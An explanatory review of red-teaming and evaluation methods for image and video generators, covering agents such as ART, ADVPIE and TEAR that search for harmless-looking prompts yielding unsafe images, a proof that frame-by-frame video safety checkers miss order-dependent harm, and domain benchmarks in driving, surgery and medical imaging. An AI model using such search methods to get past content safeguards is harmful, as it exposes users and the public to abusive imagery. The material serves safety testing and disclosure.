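Mi and colleagues tested DyEval with 23 people and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Testers found up to 2.56 times as many failures with DyEval as with 65 prompts that a language model wrote without seeing any results. The maximum was for Stable Diffusion 1.5, on four relatively objective topics. A prompt counted as a failure if at least two of its four images were wrong. This is a sounder test than FLIRT's single image, which may be bad only because of unlucky noise.

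The main drawback is the human labour required. A full search from one starting topic covers 13 topics and 260 images, not including the images needed to locate causes. The study collected 24,054 human verdicts. CLIP can reject some images automatically, but testers must still check its decisions because it handles negation and counting badly.

### Planning each round from a request

*Evaluation Agent* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) automates the tester's role as well, using two language-model agents, one that plans the test and one that writes the prompts. A user describes the test in a sentence, and the planner chooses one aspect to examine at a time. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 43 people, and 29 cared more about whether a model met their specific needs than about its general performance.

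Suppose a developer asks, "Does this model handle wet roads at night?" One round might go as follows (the details are invented):

1. The planner decides to begin with simple reflections and records its reason.
2. The prompt writer produces five prompts, such as "a wet two-lane road at night, with a red traffic light ahead". It also writes a question for each, such as "Is the light's reflection on the road red?"
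3. The generator makes an image for each prompt.
4. A vision-language model answers the questions. It reports four correct reflections and one green reflection below a red light.
5. The planner reads the answers. It concludes that the model can usually draw a single reflection and decides to test several coloured lights at once in the next round.

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, the planner can adapt to the results. If all five reflections had been wrong, it might have tried a dry road to see whether the rain was the problem. It continues testing until it judges the evidence sufficient, then writes a summary for the developer.

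However, the answers depend on the questions. If the lane markings had disappeared in all five images, the planner might never have received that information, because no question mentioned them. The developer should therefore look at the images as well as the summary.

*Open Evaluation Agent* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this work and gives a real example. Asked how precisely a user can specify relationships between objects, the system first tested two objects, then three or more, and finally unusual arrangements. The generator handled ordinary arrangements well but missed details such as a leaf in a bird's beak or a ladder reaching the ground.

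### What about 25 samples can show

Tian and colleagues compared the resources the system uses with those used by VBench, a standard test of video generators, and T2I-CompBench, which tests how well image generators combine objects and properties. Both tests divide quality into dimensions, such as colour or human action. The ranges below cover four generators per test.

| Test | Benchmark, average per dimension | Evaluation Agent, per query |
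|---|---|---|
| VBench | 290 videos, 77 to 284 minutes | 23 to 25 videos, 6 to 24 minutes |
| T2I-CompBench | 3,000 images, 141 to 386 minutes | 25 or 26 images, 5 to 8 minutes |

To check accuracy, the researchers sorted generators into five tiers on each dimension, from very low to very high, and had the system predict each generator's tier on the full benchmark. With GPT-4o as the language model, the system predicted the exact tier 44.8% of the time on VBench and came within one tier 81.3% of the time. On T2I-CompBench, the figures were 53.8% and 96.3%.

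Getting within one tier is a fairly easy test. If generators were spread evenly over the five tiers, a program that always answered "moderate" would be within one tier 60% of the time and exactly right 20% of the time. The system clearly does better on both measures, but on VBench it gets the exact tier wrong more than half the time. It is more useful for a quick impression than for ranking similar generators.

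Small samples explain some of the errors. Suppose a generator gets human actions right 80% of the time. With n independent videos, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

This is about 13 percentage points for 9 videos, 8 points for 25 and 2 points for 290. When tiers are close together, 25 videos may not be enough to tell them apart.

The researchers tested this on four dimensions where each video either passes or fails, raising the number of prompts to 30 from the default of three to nine per round. Predictions became more accurate, but most still missed the exact tier. For the video generator Latte-1, the share of predictions within one tier rose from 42.5% to 65.0%, but the share that were exact rose only from 25.0% to 27.5%. For ModelScope, the shares rose from 52.5% to 60.0% and from 7.5% to 20.0%.

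All eight generators in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VideoCrafter-0.9, both from 2022. A small sample is less informative for better generators because they fail less often. If a fault affects 2% of night scenes, the chance that it appears at least once in 25 images is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The system would probably miss it unless an early result led the planner to the right kind of scene.

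Tian and colleagues also obtained these accuracy figures with the system restricted to the benchmarks' own prompts and scoring tools. For requests that require new prompts and questions, such as one about wet roads, they give worked examples but no accuracy figure.

The 2026 version adds EA-3B, a small planning model that anyone can run locally. Tian and colleagues trained it on 10,042 steps from recorded video evaluations. For the four generators in its training data, its predicted tier was exactly right 41.3% of the time and within one tier 77.3% of the time. For three other generators, those rates fell to 31.1% and 64.9%. The 64.9% is not far above the 60% that could be achieved by guessing the same tier every time. Anyone testing a new generator would do better with a larger planning model.

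*APT* (2026) describes a similar loop that also tries to repair the generator. One agent diagnoses the generator's failures, and a second, based on GPT-5.4, summarises the recurring patterns and writes new prompts that target them. The generator then trains on those prompts before the next diagnosis.

### Compared with searching the encoder

MultiMon and the methods that examine outputs have different strengths. The table lists what each needs, what resources it uses, what it can find and how likely it is to keep finding the same fault.

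| Method | Access needed | Cost of one test | Failures it can find | Risk of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMon | the text encoder | two embeddings, no image | pairs of prompts that the encoder confuses | similar pairs can crowd the top of the ranking, though a language model groups them |
| SAGE | the generator's internals | repeated generation with gradients | missing objects and distorted images | high, as its score has no penalty for repeats |
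| Bayesian red teaming | outputs only | one output | whatever the judge can score | moderate, as it penalises shared words but not shared causes |
| FLIRT | outputs only | one output | whatever the judge can score | high if only effectiveness counts |
| FailureAtlas | outputs only | 25 images | wrong objects and attributes | moderate, as it skips extensions of a failure but not its relatives |
| DyEval | outputs only | four images and a person's time | anything the tester notices | low if the tester varies the topics |
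| Evaluation Agent | outputs only | 23 to 26 outputs for a whole query | anything its questions or tools cover | moderate, as the planner can repeat itself |

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their system can make repetitive proposals, choose tools poorly, and stop too early or not at all. They limit the number of rounds and require the planner to give a reason for each step. The limit keeps costs down, but a planner that repeats itself will still use up its rounds while producing little new information.

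The number of outputs a method needs matters most when the generator is slow. At one minute per output, FLIRT's 1,000 rounds would take a single machine about 17 hours, and FailureAtlas's 11 million images would take about 21 years. Even the Evaluation Agent can be slow for video. With EA-3B as the planner, the median evaluation took less than two minutes for ModelScope but 144 minutes for Show-1, largely because the video generators and tools differed.

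A tester can save compute by using the encoder first. MultiMon's description of a pattern, such as confusion between following a truck closely and following it at a safe distance, can serve as a topic for DyEval or a request to the Evaluation Agent. The tester then generates outputs to check a likely weakness, but should still test some prompts that the encoder separates well, since the image model can fail on those too.

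## How is the search aimed at unsafe content?

Methods that examine each output can look for unsafe content as readily as for miscounts, as long as the judge gives a safety verdict on the output instead of comparing it with the prompt. FLIRT does this for nudity and other inappropriate images, and in its basic form it mostly writes openly harmful prompts. Several other methods also require the prompt to look harmless. They count a test case as a failure only if

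prompt judge's verdict = safe, and output judge's verdict = unsafe

Requiring the prompt itself to be harmless shifts the focus from attackers to ordinary users who don't want harmful images. *ART* (2024) argues that these users matter more because they far outnumber attackers and because a text filter is unlikely to stop a harmless prompt.

An automated search steers its prompts towards harmful output, which ordinary users don't do. Its success rate therefore shows how easily a program can find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe content. The much lower rate for ordinary captions is a better guide to how often users will come across such prompts.

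### What people found by hand

Adversarial Nibbler, a 2023 competition organised by Quaye and colleagues, provides a human baseline. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted at least one pair of a prompt and an image. Participants saw up to 12 images per prompt from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which generator had made which image. Five professional safety raters checked each of the 1,518 submitted pairs. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe.

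Half the participants tried seven prompts or fewer, while one person tried 7,161 and submitted more than a third of all the pairs. The raters disagreed with participants about some kinds of harm. The table shows the number of pairs in each category, and a pair can belong to several.

| Category | According to participants | According to at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit imagery | 821 | 769 |
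| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic imagery | 322 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 38 |

Raters mostly confirmed the nudity and violence, but almost never the stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues think that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. A majority vote may therefore discard harms that only some groups recognise. The participants weren't very representative either, as website statistics suggest that more than half were in North America and hardly any in Africa.

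Writing a harmless prompt that produces a harmful image was difficult even for people. Most raters considered the prompt safe in only 52.5% of the prompt-image pairs. The published counts imply that about 31% of pairs had a prompt that most raters considered safe and an image that most did not.

Quaye and colleagues also ran a set of proprietary safety classifiers on the pairs. The classifiers missed about 14% of the images and 69% of the prompts that people had rated unsafe. When people objected to a prompt that the classifiers had passed, the image was unsafe 87% of the time, so people apparently recognised an intention that the classifiers did not detect. Automated methods usually rely on classifiers to decide whether a prompt looks harmless, so they count some prompts as safe that would make a human moderator suspicious.

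### Expanding human prompts by machine

The competition took months and produced an unbalanced collection of prompts. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extend it. The researchers selected 250 human prompts from each of the four main categories, including some from later rounds, and had four language models write variants. The models followed seven general approaches that the researchers had identified in the human prompts. A clustering program kept four dissimilar variants from every 20 written for a prompt. About 12 hours of computation produced 27,650 new prompts, and five generators each made one image per prompt.

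The researchers counted the places named in the prompts and measured their variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each name's share of all mentions. H is highest when many names appear equally often, and 2 to the power H is the number of equally common names that would give the same H. The last three columns show the share of images that each of three classifiers flagged as unsafe.

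| Set of prompts | Number | Places | Entropy | NudeNet | Q16 | Stable Diffusion filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | 1,000 | 58 | 5.28 | 41.1% | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Machine variants, human prompt only | 1,000 | 186 | 6.34 | 40.0% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| Machine prompts, human approaches only | 1,050 | 130 | 5.99 | 51.4% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Machine variants, both kinds of guidance | 27,650 | 535 | 7.48 | 30.8% | 11.7% | 36.3% |

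The entropy of the full set corresponds to about 179 equally common place names, compared with 39 for the human prompts. But the full set is almost 28 times larger, and one of the seven approaches was to change the location, so more places were bound to appear. In a fairer comparison, the set of 1,000 machine variants contains three times as many places as the human set of the same size, which suggests that language models add variety.

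The success rate fell on two classifiers and rose on the third. The average was 25% for the human prompts and 26% for the full set, which Quaye and colleagues describe as comparable. The comparison puts the machine prompts at a disadvantage, because participants had picked out the human set's images as harmful, while nobody selected the new ones. But the whole rise comes from the Stable Diffusion filter, which checks only for sexual content. It flagged 41% of the images from the bias category and 40% from the sexual category, so some of its flags may be false positives.

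### ART: a writer, a guide and judges

ART needs no human prompt to start from. It divides the work among three kinds of models:

- The *writer*, a language model, writes the prompts.
- The *guide*, a vision-language model, looks at each prompt and the resulting image, then gives instructions for moving the next prompt closer to the target category.
- The *judges*, four classifiers for text and six for images, decide at the end which prompts were safe and which images were unsafe. They don't influence the search.

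A tester sets the target by giving ART the name of a category and a list of keywords. The paper covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity, with 81 keywords in all. Every search begins with the prompt "a pic of a cat" and runs for 50 rounds of about 20 seconds each, or roughly 17 minutes in total.

Ordinary language models weren't good at these roles, so the researchers trained both the writer and the guide. They used 8,183 prompts from Lexica, a public gallery of prompts and images. Text classifiers had labeled these prompts safe, but at least one image classifier had flagged their images. Because real users wrote the prompts, ART also learned their biases. For example, its prompts about hate tend to involve particular countries and religions.

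Across the seven categories, an average of 56.25% of ART's prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% on version 2.1 and 63.31% on Stable Diffusion XL. Ordinary photo captions succeeded 6.27% of the time on version 1.5. None of the generators had a safety filter attached.

A safe prompt counted as a success if any of the six image classifiers flagged any of the five images generated from it, which is a lenient criterion. For violence on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 78% of the safe prompts succeeded, although even the strictest classifier flagged only 34% of the images. The successes for violence and illegal activity included many pictures of guns, war and ruins, and many people would not consider all of them harmful. But the same criterion applied to the ordinary captions, so it can't by itself explain a ninefold difference.

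*ART* also compares its prompts with those from the Adversarial Nibbler competition on a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev. The published counts imply that 64% of ART's prompts succeeded, compared with 47% of 255 prompts from the competition. ART had the advantage of receiving FLUX's images as it ran, whereas people had written the competition prompts for older generators.

### ADVPIE: learning from earlier attempts

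ADVPIE, the system by Ma and colleagues that scores prompt and image separately, works without training. Its *policy agent* writes the prompts, and its *judge agent* returns each score with a reason, a safety label and a category of harm.

A single verdict doesn't show whether the search is making progress, so the policy agent also receives two kinds of comparison. *Global* feedback lists the earlier prompts whose images had the highest harm scores. *Relative* feedback compares the last two attempts to show whether the latest change helped. ADVPIE also keeps an average score for each token it has used and makes high-scoring tokens more likely in later prompts. A repetition penalty keeps the search from using the same few words every time.

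Ma and colleagues tested what each part contributes, using one generator and the sexual category. The full system succeeded 37.7% of the time. The rate fell to 30.5% without the judge's reasons and to 27.3% without any feedback. Removing only the score comparisons lowered it to 21.8%, which is worse than removing all feedback. They suggest that the policy agent drifts towards ineffective or openly harmful prompts when it has no successful examples to follow.

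The main tests covered 11 categories, with 30 harmless starting prompts for each. Over 20 rounds, the generator made three images per prompt. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the prompt and a vision-language model classified at least one of the images as unsafe. The table shows the results for four open generators, two of which had extra safety training.

| Judge of success | Safe SD 1.5 | Safe SD 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-schnell |
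|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 30.5% | 32.5% | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA Guard | 24.7% | 23.6% | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| At least two of three people | 11.5% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| All three people | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Gemma 3 also serves as the judge agent during the search, so its row partly reflects how well ADVPIE optimized for its own judge. LLaVA Guard was not used in the search, but its rates were still 1.6 to 4.5 times as high as those from a majority of people. Part of the gap arises because the human test was stricter. People assessed individual images instead of three per prompt, and they also had to find the prompt harmless. ADVPIE still outperformed the other methods when people judged the results. On FLUX, it succeeded 11.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for ART, 5.0% for FLIRT and 1.0% for Groot. The automatic judges therefore correctly ranked ADVPIE above the other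 methods, but their rates are poor estimates of how often people would see harm.

It is much harder to get unsafe images from current commercial generators. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) retested several earlier methods, counting only images that people labelled as explicit violations. Some of these methods had reported success rates of around 30% on DALL·E 3, but in the retest the rates fell to nearly zero. ART's models elicited no confirmed violations from a local generator with strict moderation. The paper's own method reached at most 13% on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2.

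### Harm in the order of events

A video can be harmful even when each of its frames is harmless on its own. For example, a clip of one person helping another up from the ground can look like a push when played backwards, even though the frames are the same and none of them has to show violence.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, prove that some safety checkers can't detect this kind of harm. Consider a checker that scores every frame and blocks the clip if the highest score is above a limit:

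clip score = max(score of frame 1, ..., score of frame T)

If three frames score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the clip gets the highest score, 0.3, in any order. The checker must therefore either block both the harmful clip and its harmless reordering or let both through. The same is true of a checker that averages information from the frames, ignoring their order.

The researchers showed 110 participants clips that had passed a frame-by-frame checker. Participants would have blocked 70.6% of these clips, but only 16.0% of the same clips with their frames shuffled and 5.0% of harmless clips. About a third of the clips that passed contained an unsafe frame that the checker hadn't sampled, and checking every frame would catch those. For the rest, a checker has to take the order of the frames into account. An experimental detector that did so scored a harmful clip above its own shuffled version about 74%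 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025) searches for failures of this kind by training a language model to write prompts through trial and reward. Part of the reward favours prompts that a classifier labels harmless and that resemble a set of examples. The rest comes from a scoring model that takes the finished video's frames in order and measures how well the whole clip matches the harmful event and whether it is consistent over time. A vision-language model then uses the video and the judges' comments to revise the prompt. Success rates on the five generators rose from between 57% and 71% before revision to between 83% and 95% after eight rounds.

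The main experiment used 390 harmful starting prompts, 65 for each of six categories: violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. GPT-4o classified each video as harmful or harmless. The table gives the success rates on two open generators.

| Generator | TEAR | FLIRT | ART | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Video | 82.3% | 57.2% | 52.6% | 2.6% |
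| Wan 2.2 | 80.5% | 56.4% | 49.7% | 2.3% |

In their CVPR 2026 abstract, He and colleagues give FLIRT's 57% success rate as the best earlier result. But FLIRT and ART were designed for images and had to be adapted for the comparison. About half of FLIRT's prompts passed the text classifiers, compared with about 95% of TEAR's. TEAR can also work without harmful starting prompts, with success rates of 79.2% and 76.9%.

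On three commercial services, Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Ray 2, the rates were about 85% or higher for most categories. The rate for pornography was under 80%, and Ray 2 did slightly better than the other two services. These figures are far above the 13% that Kharlapenko and colleagues achieved on image services. Video services may have weaker protection, but different judging methods could also explain much of the gap, since one study used GPT-4o and the other used people applying a strict definition.

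TEAR's success rates measure how often a mostly harmless-looking prompt leads to an unsafe video, not how much of the harm depends on the order of events. A video with one plainly violent frame counts as a success, and He and colleagues don't report what happens when the frames are shuffled.

A search can also overstate its success by keeping lucky results. When Cao and colleagues scored their own prompt search on the videos it had selected, it appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for plain benchmark prompts. With fresh random noise, the rates were 21.1% and 13.8%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. TEAR could have the same problem, because it revises each prompt until the prompt succeeds. However, luck with a single video can't explain why prompts tuned for one of its five generators succeeded on the others 76.4% of the time, on average.

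### Should researchers publish the failures they find?

Prompts that help developers repair a model can also help people abuse it. Tong and colleagues faced this problem when testing Midjourney's safety filter. Using two of MultiMon's patterns, they needed less than ten minutes of human work to write many harmless-sounding prompts that produced gory images. They sent the results to Midjourney before publishing. They had chosen a closed service because its owner can repair the model and withdraw the old version.

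The MultiMon paper gives three reasons for thinking that tools like MultiMon help defenders more than attackers. One is that an attacker needs only one failure, while a designer has to find them all, so a tool that finds many is more useful to the designer. This is convincing if attackers can easily find a first failure themselves. Where failures are rare, as on the image services that Kharlapenko and colleagues tested, the first one is hard to find, and a tool that finds it could help an attacker a lot. The designer also benefits only after repairing what the tool finds, while an attacker can use a failure immediately.

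Tong and colleagues also argue that companies can search their users' private prompts, while attackers have to rely on public text. Companies that host their own generators do have this advantage, but it is smaller for developers of open models, who don't see the prompts people run on their own computers. Public galleries such as Lexica, which supplied training data for ART, also narrow the gap. The argument applies mainly to methods that search a corpus, and less to ADVPIE, which needs only a few starting prompts and access to the generator.

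The remaining argument for disclosure comes from computer security, where experience suggests that attackers eventually find hidden flaws, so it is better to disclose them early and let designers fix them. There is some evidence that designers do, since Kharlapenko and colleagues report that human-written prompts that once worked on commercial systems often no longer do. But a developer can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Telling one company may not be enough either, because TEAR's prompts often worked on several generators. The argument is also stronger for telling developers than for telling everyone.

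In practice, researchers publish some things and hold back others.

| Work | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Quaye and colleagues, the competition | prompts and ratings | results for individual generators |
| Quaye and colleagues, the expanded prompts | human prompts and code | the new prompts |
| *ART* | datasets and trained models | – |
| Ma and colleagues | code | prompts and harmful images, apart from examples in the paper |
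| Kharlapenko and colleagues | code, a local test system and the judge's criteria for three categories (all planned) | successful prompts, strategies and images, and the criteria for hate and suicide |

The competition's organisers withheld results for individual generators partly to avoid publicising weaknesses that abusers could exploit. They also note that companies may change the models and filters behind a service at any time, which would make a ranking unreliable.

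Withholding prompts stops casual copying but does less to stop someone with technical skill. Anyone with the human prompts, the code and access to the language models could produce a set much like the 27,650 withheld prompts in about half a day. *ART* acknowledges that abusers could use its datasets but releases them to help others build better tests. Kharlapenko and colleagues contacted the affected companies before publication and decided category by category whether to release the judge's criteria, since a precise description of what counts as a violation can guide an attacker's search as well as a tester's.

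## What fails in driving, medical and robot scenes?

Most of the evidence about failures in specific fields comes from test sets that experts built, not from automated searches. These test sets give failure rates, while MultiMon's driving errors were selected examples. Every case in them was chosen in advance, so they can't be used to search for a generator's weak points. But an automated search could use parts of them, such as their rules for what counts as a correct scene, error categories and written criteria for a judge.

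Nearly all of these tests give the generator a starting picture along with the text prompt, so their rates measure how well it continues or edits a given scene. The rates for text alone could be different.

### Traffic at a junction

For TrafficImag, Li and colleagues added or removed one vehicle in real footage of a junction and had a generator produce the next eight seconds. In detail, the four conditions that every video must meet are:

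- The change is present and lasts. An added car must be in a lane, at the right size and angle, and a removed car must not reappear.
- The vehicle under test follows a legal route through the junction, reaches the planned exit, and stops or moves as instructed.
- Vehicles whose paths cross go in the planned order and don't drive through each other.
- Everything else stays as it was. The camera doesn't move, and no other road user appears, vanishes or changes behaviour without a reason.

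A video in which a car makes a perfect turn therefore fails if an extra car appears behind it.

Li and colleagues ran 20 scenarios three times on each of three generators: Seedance 2.0 from ByteDance, Sora 2 Pro from OpenAI and Veo 3.1 from Google. Three people rated the videos without knowing which generator had made them. The table shows the share of videos that met all four conditions and, for some of the individual checks, the share that passed.

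| Generator | All four conditions | Legal route | Order of passage | Other traffic unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 55.0% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 43.3% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 35.0% | 58.3% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

Seedance's lead over Sora is only seven videos out of 60, and three runs of the same scenario are not independent tests, so their order is uncertain. The 12-video gap between Seedance and Veo is more convincing. The generators also tended to make different errors. Sora's vehicles often moved too cautiously or didn't complete their route, while Veo more often changed other traffic or lost the requested route.

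These generators received much more than a text prompt. Their inputs included an edited opening frame that already contained the change, a structured record of what each affected vehicle should do, boxes marking those vehicles, the legal route, and a list of things that had to stay the same. Li and colleagues measured how much these inputs helped by adding them to Seedance one step at a time.

| Inputs | Change present | Legal route | Order of passage | Other traffic unchanged | All four |
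|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 48.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| + edited opening frame | 81.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| + records of planned behaviour | 83.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 40.0% |
| + boxes marking the vehicles | 85.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| + legal routes and fixed elements | 88.3% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 81.7% | 55.0% |

For someone who only types a request, 23.3% is the more relevant figure. The edited frame makes the video start correctly but hardly improves the route or the order in which the cars pass, which makes sense because a still picture can't show where they should go next.

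A video that breaks one condition often breaks others too. If the four conditions failed independently, the share of videos passing all of them with a direct prompt would be

0.483 × 0.417 × 0.383 × 0.583 ≈ 4.5%

The actual share was 23.3%, so the failures must be concentrated in fewer videos. An automated search that counted each broken rule as a separate failure would therefore overstate how much it had found.

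Some errors began before the video generator ran, when other models edited the opening frames and wrote the behaviour records. When Li and colleagues used checked versions of both, Seedance's success rate rose from 55.0% to 76.7%. The remaining failures probably come from the video generator itself. Failures are also hard to fix by prompting, since one retry with an added instruction fixed only four of the 27 failed videos.

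### The view from the car

*DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video models on 400 driving scenes. Each model received a picture of the road ahead and a written description of what should happen. Half the scenes came from the internet and included snow, fog, floods and sandstorms. The other half came from driving datasets and specified the path the car should take.

To check whether the car in a generated video follows its path, a program reconstructs the camera's movement from the way the scenery shifts between frames. One of the measures is then the average distance between the requested and reconstructed positions over T moments:

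average displacement error = (1/T) × Σ distance at moment t

Suppose the car should be 10, 20 and 30 metres along a straight road at three moments, and the video puts it at 10, 18 and 26 metres. The average error is (0 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2 metres. The result depends on the reconstruction, which is probably least reliable when the scenery warps.

DrivingGen also checks whether the car's movement is smooth and physically possible, and whether other road users change appearance or disappear unnaturally. Another measure, taken from a standard for automotive cameras, detects flicker that could disturb a car's perception system. Ordinary image-quality scores can miss all of these problems.

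Zhou and colleagues found that general video models produced better-looking scenes but broke the physics of vehicle motion, while models built for driving produced more realistic motion but worse-looking scenes. A developer who chose a generator for its picture quality could therefore get less realistic vehicle motion. *WorldLens* (2026), which tests driving models on five aspects including control and usefulness for other tasks, similarly reports that generated scenes "look convincing but often fail physically or behaviorally".

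### Surgery

*How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SurgVeo, a test built from 50 clips of six real operations. Three were keyhole operations to remove the uterus, and three were operations on the pituitary gland through the nose. For each clip, Google's Veo 3 received a text prompt and a single frame from just before an action, then generated the next eight seconds.

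Two surgeons from the relevant specialty watched the real continuation for reference, then rated the generated one at one, three and eight seconds. They gave it 1 to 5 points on each of four levels, with 5 meaning indistinguishable from reality. The table shows the average scores at one and eight seconds for videos generated from a prompt that named only the type of operation.

| Level | What the surgeons judged | Keyhole surgery, 1 s → 8 s | Pituitary surgery, 1 s → 8 s |
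|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | clarity, lighting, texture and smoothness | 3.72 → 3.56 | 3.88 → 3.41 |
| Instruments | whether the tools move as a surgeon would move them | 3.36 → 1.78 | 2.77 → 1.75 |
| Tissue response | whether tissue deforms and bleeds realistically | 3.06 → 1.64 | 2.84 → 1.78 |
| Intent | whether the actions serve a sensible surgical purpose | 3.11 → 1.61 | 2.03 → 1.13 |

The videos kept most of their visual quality for the full eight seconds, but their surgical content deteriorated quickly. The high early scores for keyhole surgery are not very impressive, because little can go wrong in the first second after a real frame. For pituitary surgery, the intent score was already low within that first second.

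In one example, the real surgeon used a scalpel, but Veo 3 generated an instrument that doesn't exist. In another, a suction tool dragged away a block of gel foam as if it were attached, when it should have removed only loose fluid and debris from the surface. Visual distortions made up 6.2% of the errors the surgeons identified in keyhole surgery and 2.8% in pituitary surgery.

A single frame often has several reasonable continuations, so comparing the output with the real one may be too strict. In one case, Veo 3 showed someone wiping the dura, the membrane around the brain, with a cotton pad. The surgeons recorded an error because the real surgeon had applied glue, which the model had little chance of predicting from the picture alone.

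Chen and colleagues partly tested this explanation with a second prompt that also named the current stage of the operation. If missing information were the main problem, naming the stage should have raised the intent scores considerably. After eight seconds, the score rose from 1.61 to 1.81 for keyhole surgery and from 1.13 to 1.17 for pituitary surgery. Most of the other scores stayed the same or fell slightly. With only two raters per specialty, differences this small mean little.

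Naming the stage of surgery in the prompt didn't help Veo 3 much. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is fundamentally unable to reason about surgery, but a more detailed prompt might help. In TrafficImag, generators improved a lot when given explicit instructions about each vehicle, and nobody gave Veo 3 the surgical equivalent, such as a description of how each instrument should move. The surgical study also covers only one generator, which Google has since updated.

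### Medical pictures and scans

MedEBench (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tests image editing with 1,182 pairs of pictures from before and after a medical procedure, covering 70 tasks and 13 parts of the body. A model receives the "before" picture and an instruction, for example to add a missing tooth or straighten a spine. GPT-4o then compares the edited picture with the original, the real "after" picture and a written description of the expected change.

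Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of the seven models tested, with an average editing accuracy of 0.68 out of 1. The table shows its scores for six parts of the body.

| Part of the body | Editing accuracy | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Nose | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Teeth | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Digestive tract | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Eyes | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Spine | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The edited spines look about as good as the edited skin but are only half as accurate. No other model did better on spines. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the regular structure of bones, since a model must straighten the spine without disturbing the ribs or the alignment of the vertebrae. They also argue that small errors in such a regular structure are easy to see, but the visual quality score suggests that GPT-4o didn't rate the resulting pictures as much less realistic.

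A model can also score well by doing very little. InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, had the highest score for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged (0.86) but an editing accuracy of only 0.50. To find out why its edits failed, Liu and colleagues examined which part of the picture the model focused on and compared this area with the part that needed to change:

overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

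When asked to remove a birthmark, InstructPix2Pix focused on roughly the right place (an overlap of 0.70) but failed to remove it. In other cases, especially when it had to add or reconstruct something, it focused on the wrong part of the body. These two failures might need different fixes, although both would count as wrong edits.

The models in MedEBench always start from a real picture, which limits how far the anatomy can go wrong. *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models* (Das, Sakib and Ahmed, 2025) instead had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash create scans from text alone. One prompt asked for a chest X-ray that clearly showed toe fractures, which is impossible because a chest X-ray doesn't include the feet. GPT-4o produced a chest X-ray with broken finger bones laid over it. Gemini made separate images of the chest and the foot and explained why one scan could not show both.

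Das and colleagues then tried 50 impossible prompts. GPT-4o generated implausible images for 66% of them and Gemini for 30%. When the researchers added to the prompt that the image was for research, the rates rose to 94% and 46%. They don't describe any independent raters for this count, and both models are now old, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how these two models behaved in 2025.

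Impossible requests are a problem for any judge that only compares the image with the prompt. When prompted for an abdominal ultrasound showing a brain tumour, GPT-4o drew brain-like structures inside the abdomen. The picture arguably matches the request, but no such scan could exist. A better response would be to refuse or explain the problem, as Gemini did with the toes. A test therefore needs to check whether the request is anatomically possible before comparing the image with it.

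The study's other examples are less convincing as errors. When a prompt mentioned fluid around the lungs without naming a side, both models put it on the right. Such a scan is possible, so this would be a fault only if a model nearly always chose the same side, which one image per model can't show. Das and colleagues also object to surgical clips in scans of a cancer patient, but the prompt said the patient had had surgery.

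### Robot arms and cars with one cause changed

A video of a robot picking up a pen can look correct even if the generator would have produced the same video for any instruction. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares pairs of videos that start from the same frame. Their prompts differ in one physical detail, such as how hard a car brakes or whether a gripper closes before or after reaching an object, and neither prompt states the outcome. Like MultiMon, this is a test for erroneous agreement, but in videos instead of embeddings.

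The test has 190 pairs of prompts for driving and 129 for robot arms. With nine generators, this gives 2,871 pairs of videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers four yes-or-no questions about each pair:

- Do the actions differ in the way the prompts require?
- Do the movements match until the change and then diverge as physics predicts?
- Does the background stay the same in both videos?
- Do the final outcomes differ in the right direction?

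Each generator's overall score is the average of its pass rates on the four questions. The best was 51.7%, for xAI's Grok Imagine, followed by 50.9% for Veo 3.1. Four open generators averaged 27.8%. However, two identical videos would fail every question except the one about the background and still score

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25%

An overall score of 27.8% is therefore close to what a generator would get by ignoring the difference between the prompts. The outcome question alone is more informative. Grok Imagine passed it for 45.1% of pairs, Veo 3.1 for 44.8%, and HunyuanVideo 1.5, one of the open generators, for 10.7%.

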